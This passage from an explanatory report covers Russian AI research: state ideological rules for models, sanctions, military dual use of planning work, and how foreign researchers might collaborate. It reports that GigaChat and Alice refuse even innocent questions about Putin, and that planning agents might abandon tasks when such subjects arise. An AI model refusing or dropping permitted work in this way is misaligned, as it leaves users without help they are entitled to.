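State support also comes with demands. A new law adds Russia's "spiritual and moral values" to the rules for AI and defines "sovereign" and "national" models, according to Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026). In the accompanying interview, researcher Anna Ryzhova explains why Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's Alice AI refuse even innocent questions about Putin. The state has also made ChatGPT harder to access without banning it. In December, Kremlin official Boris Rapoport said the state needed to build its preferred ideology into AI quickly, and that more than half of Russian AI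 users rely on foreign models.

None of this has much effect on a program that stacks crates. It could matter for agents that plan in text, because a model that refuses to discuss certain subjects may abandon a task when one comes up. Researchers with the weights could try to train the refusals away, but they might be reluctant to do so if they could have to explain it to the authorities. The pressure on foreign models is a greater practical risk, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and American. If downloading or using them became difficult, the community would lose its cheapest way of staying close to the leaders.

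### How far foreign researchers can take part

Most foreign researchers could easily read the community's papers and download its code, as they already can with XLand-MiniGrid. Collaborating is harder because a foreign member who contributes code, lends computing time or accepts money may be dealing with a Russian institution. Whether that is legal depends on the member's country and the institution. For example, the United States imposed blocking sanctions on Sberbank in 2022, so an American researcher would need legal advice before joining Sberbank's laboratory with ITMO.

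The ethical question remains even for organizations that are not under sanctions. Kontur's *Russia's AI industry fuels the war*, an October 2026 Ukrainian study of 106 Russian AI companies, found that most were not under sanctions. It also found that civilian state universities, as well as military ones, contribute to Russia's military AI. Its main uses in drones are navigating without GPS and recognizing people and vehicles. Kontur wants tighter sanctions, so it has a reason to stress these links, but a foreign university would probably ask about them anyway. Planning is a sensitive subject because a program that guides a robot through a warehouse without GPS has an obvious use in a drone.

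Oseledets says that Russian science is not isolated. He says that sanctions often get in the way, but that not all foreign colleagues support them. He advises researchers to keep publishing abroad and, where some venues are closed to Russians, to organise new ones and invite foreigners. He points to NTIRE 2026, an international image-processing competition that researchers from AIRI and the Russian Academy of Sciences helped to organise. Kurenkov's group has also kept up its international links, with a paper at the Montréal conference in August.

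A competition is a good model because people can take part without joining anything. The organisers publish tasks and a scoring program, and teams anywhere submit their agents. A foreign team needs no contract or shared bank account, and it can keep its own code if the rules allow. A planning community could start this way, with its servers and some of its organisers outside Russia. Foreigners would trust it more easily if it also published who funds it, which institutions employ its organisers, and whether any of them do military work.
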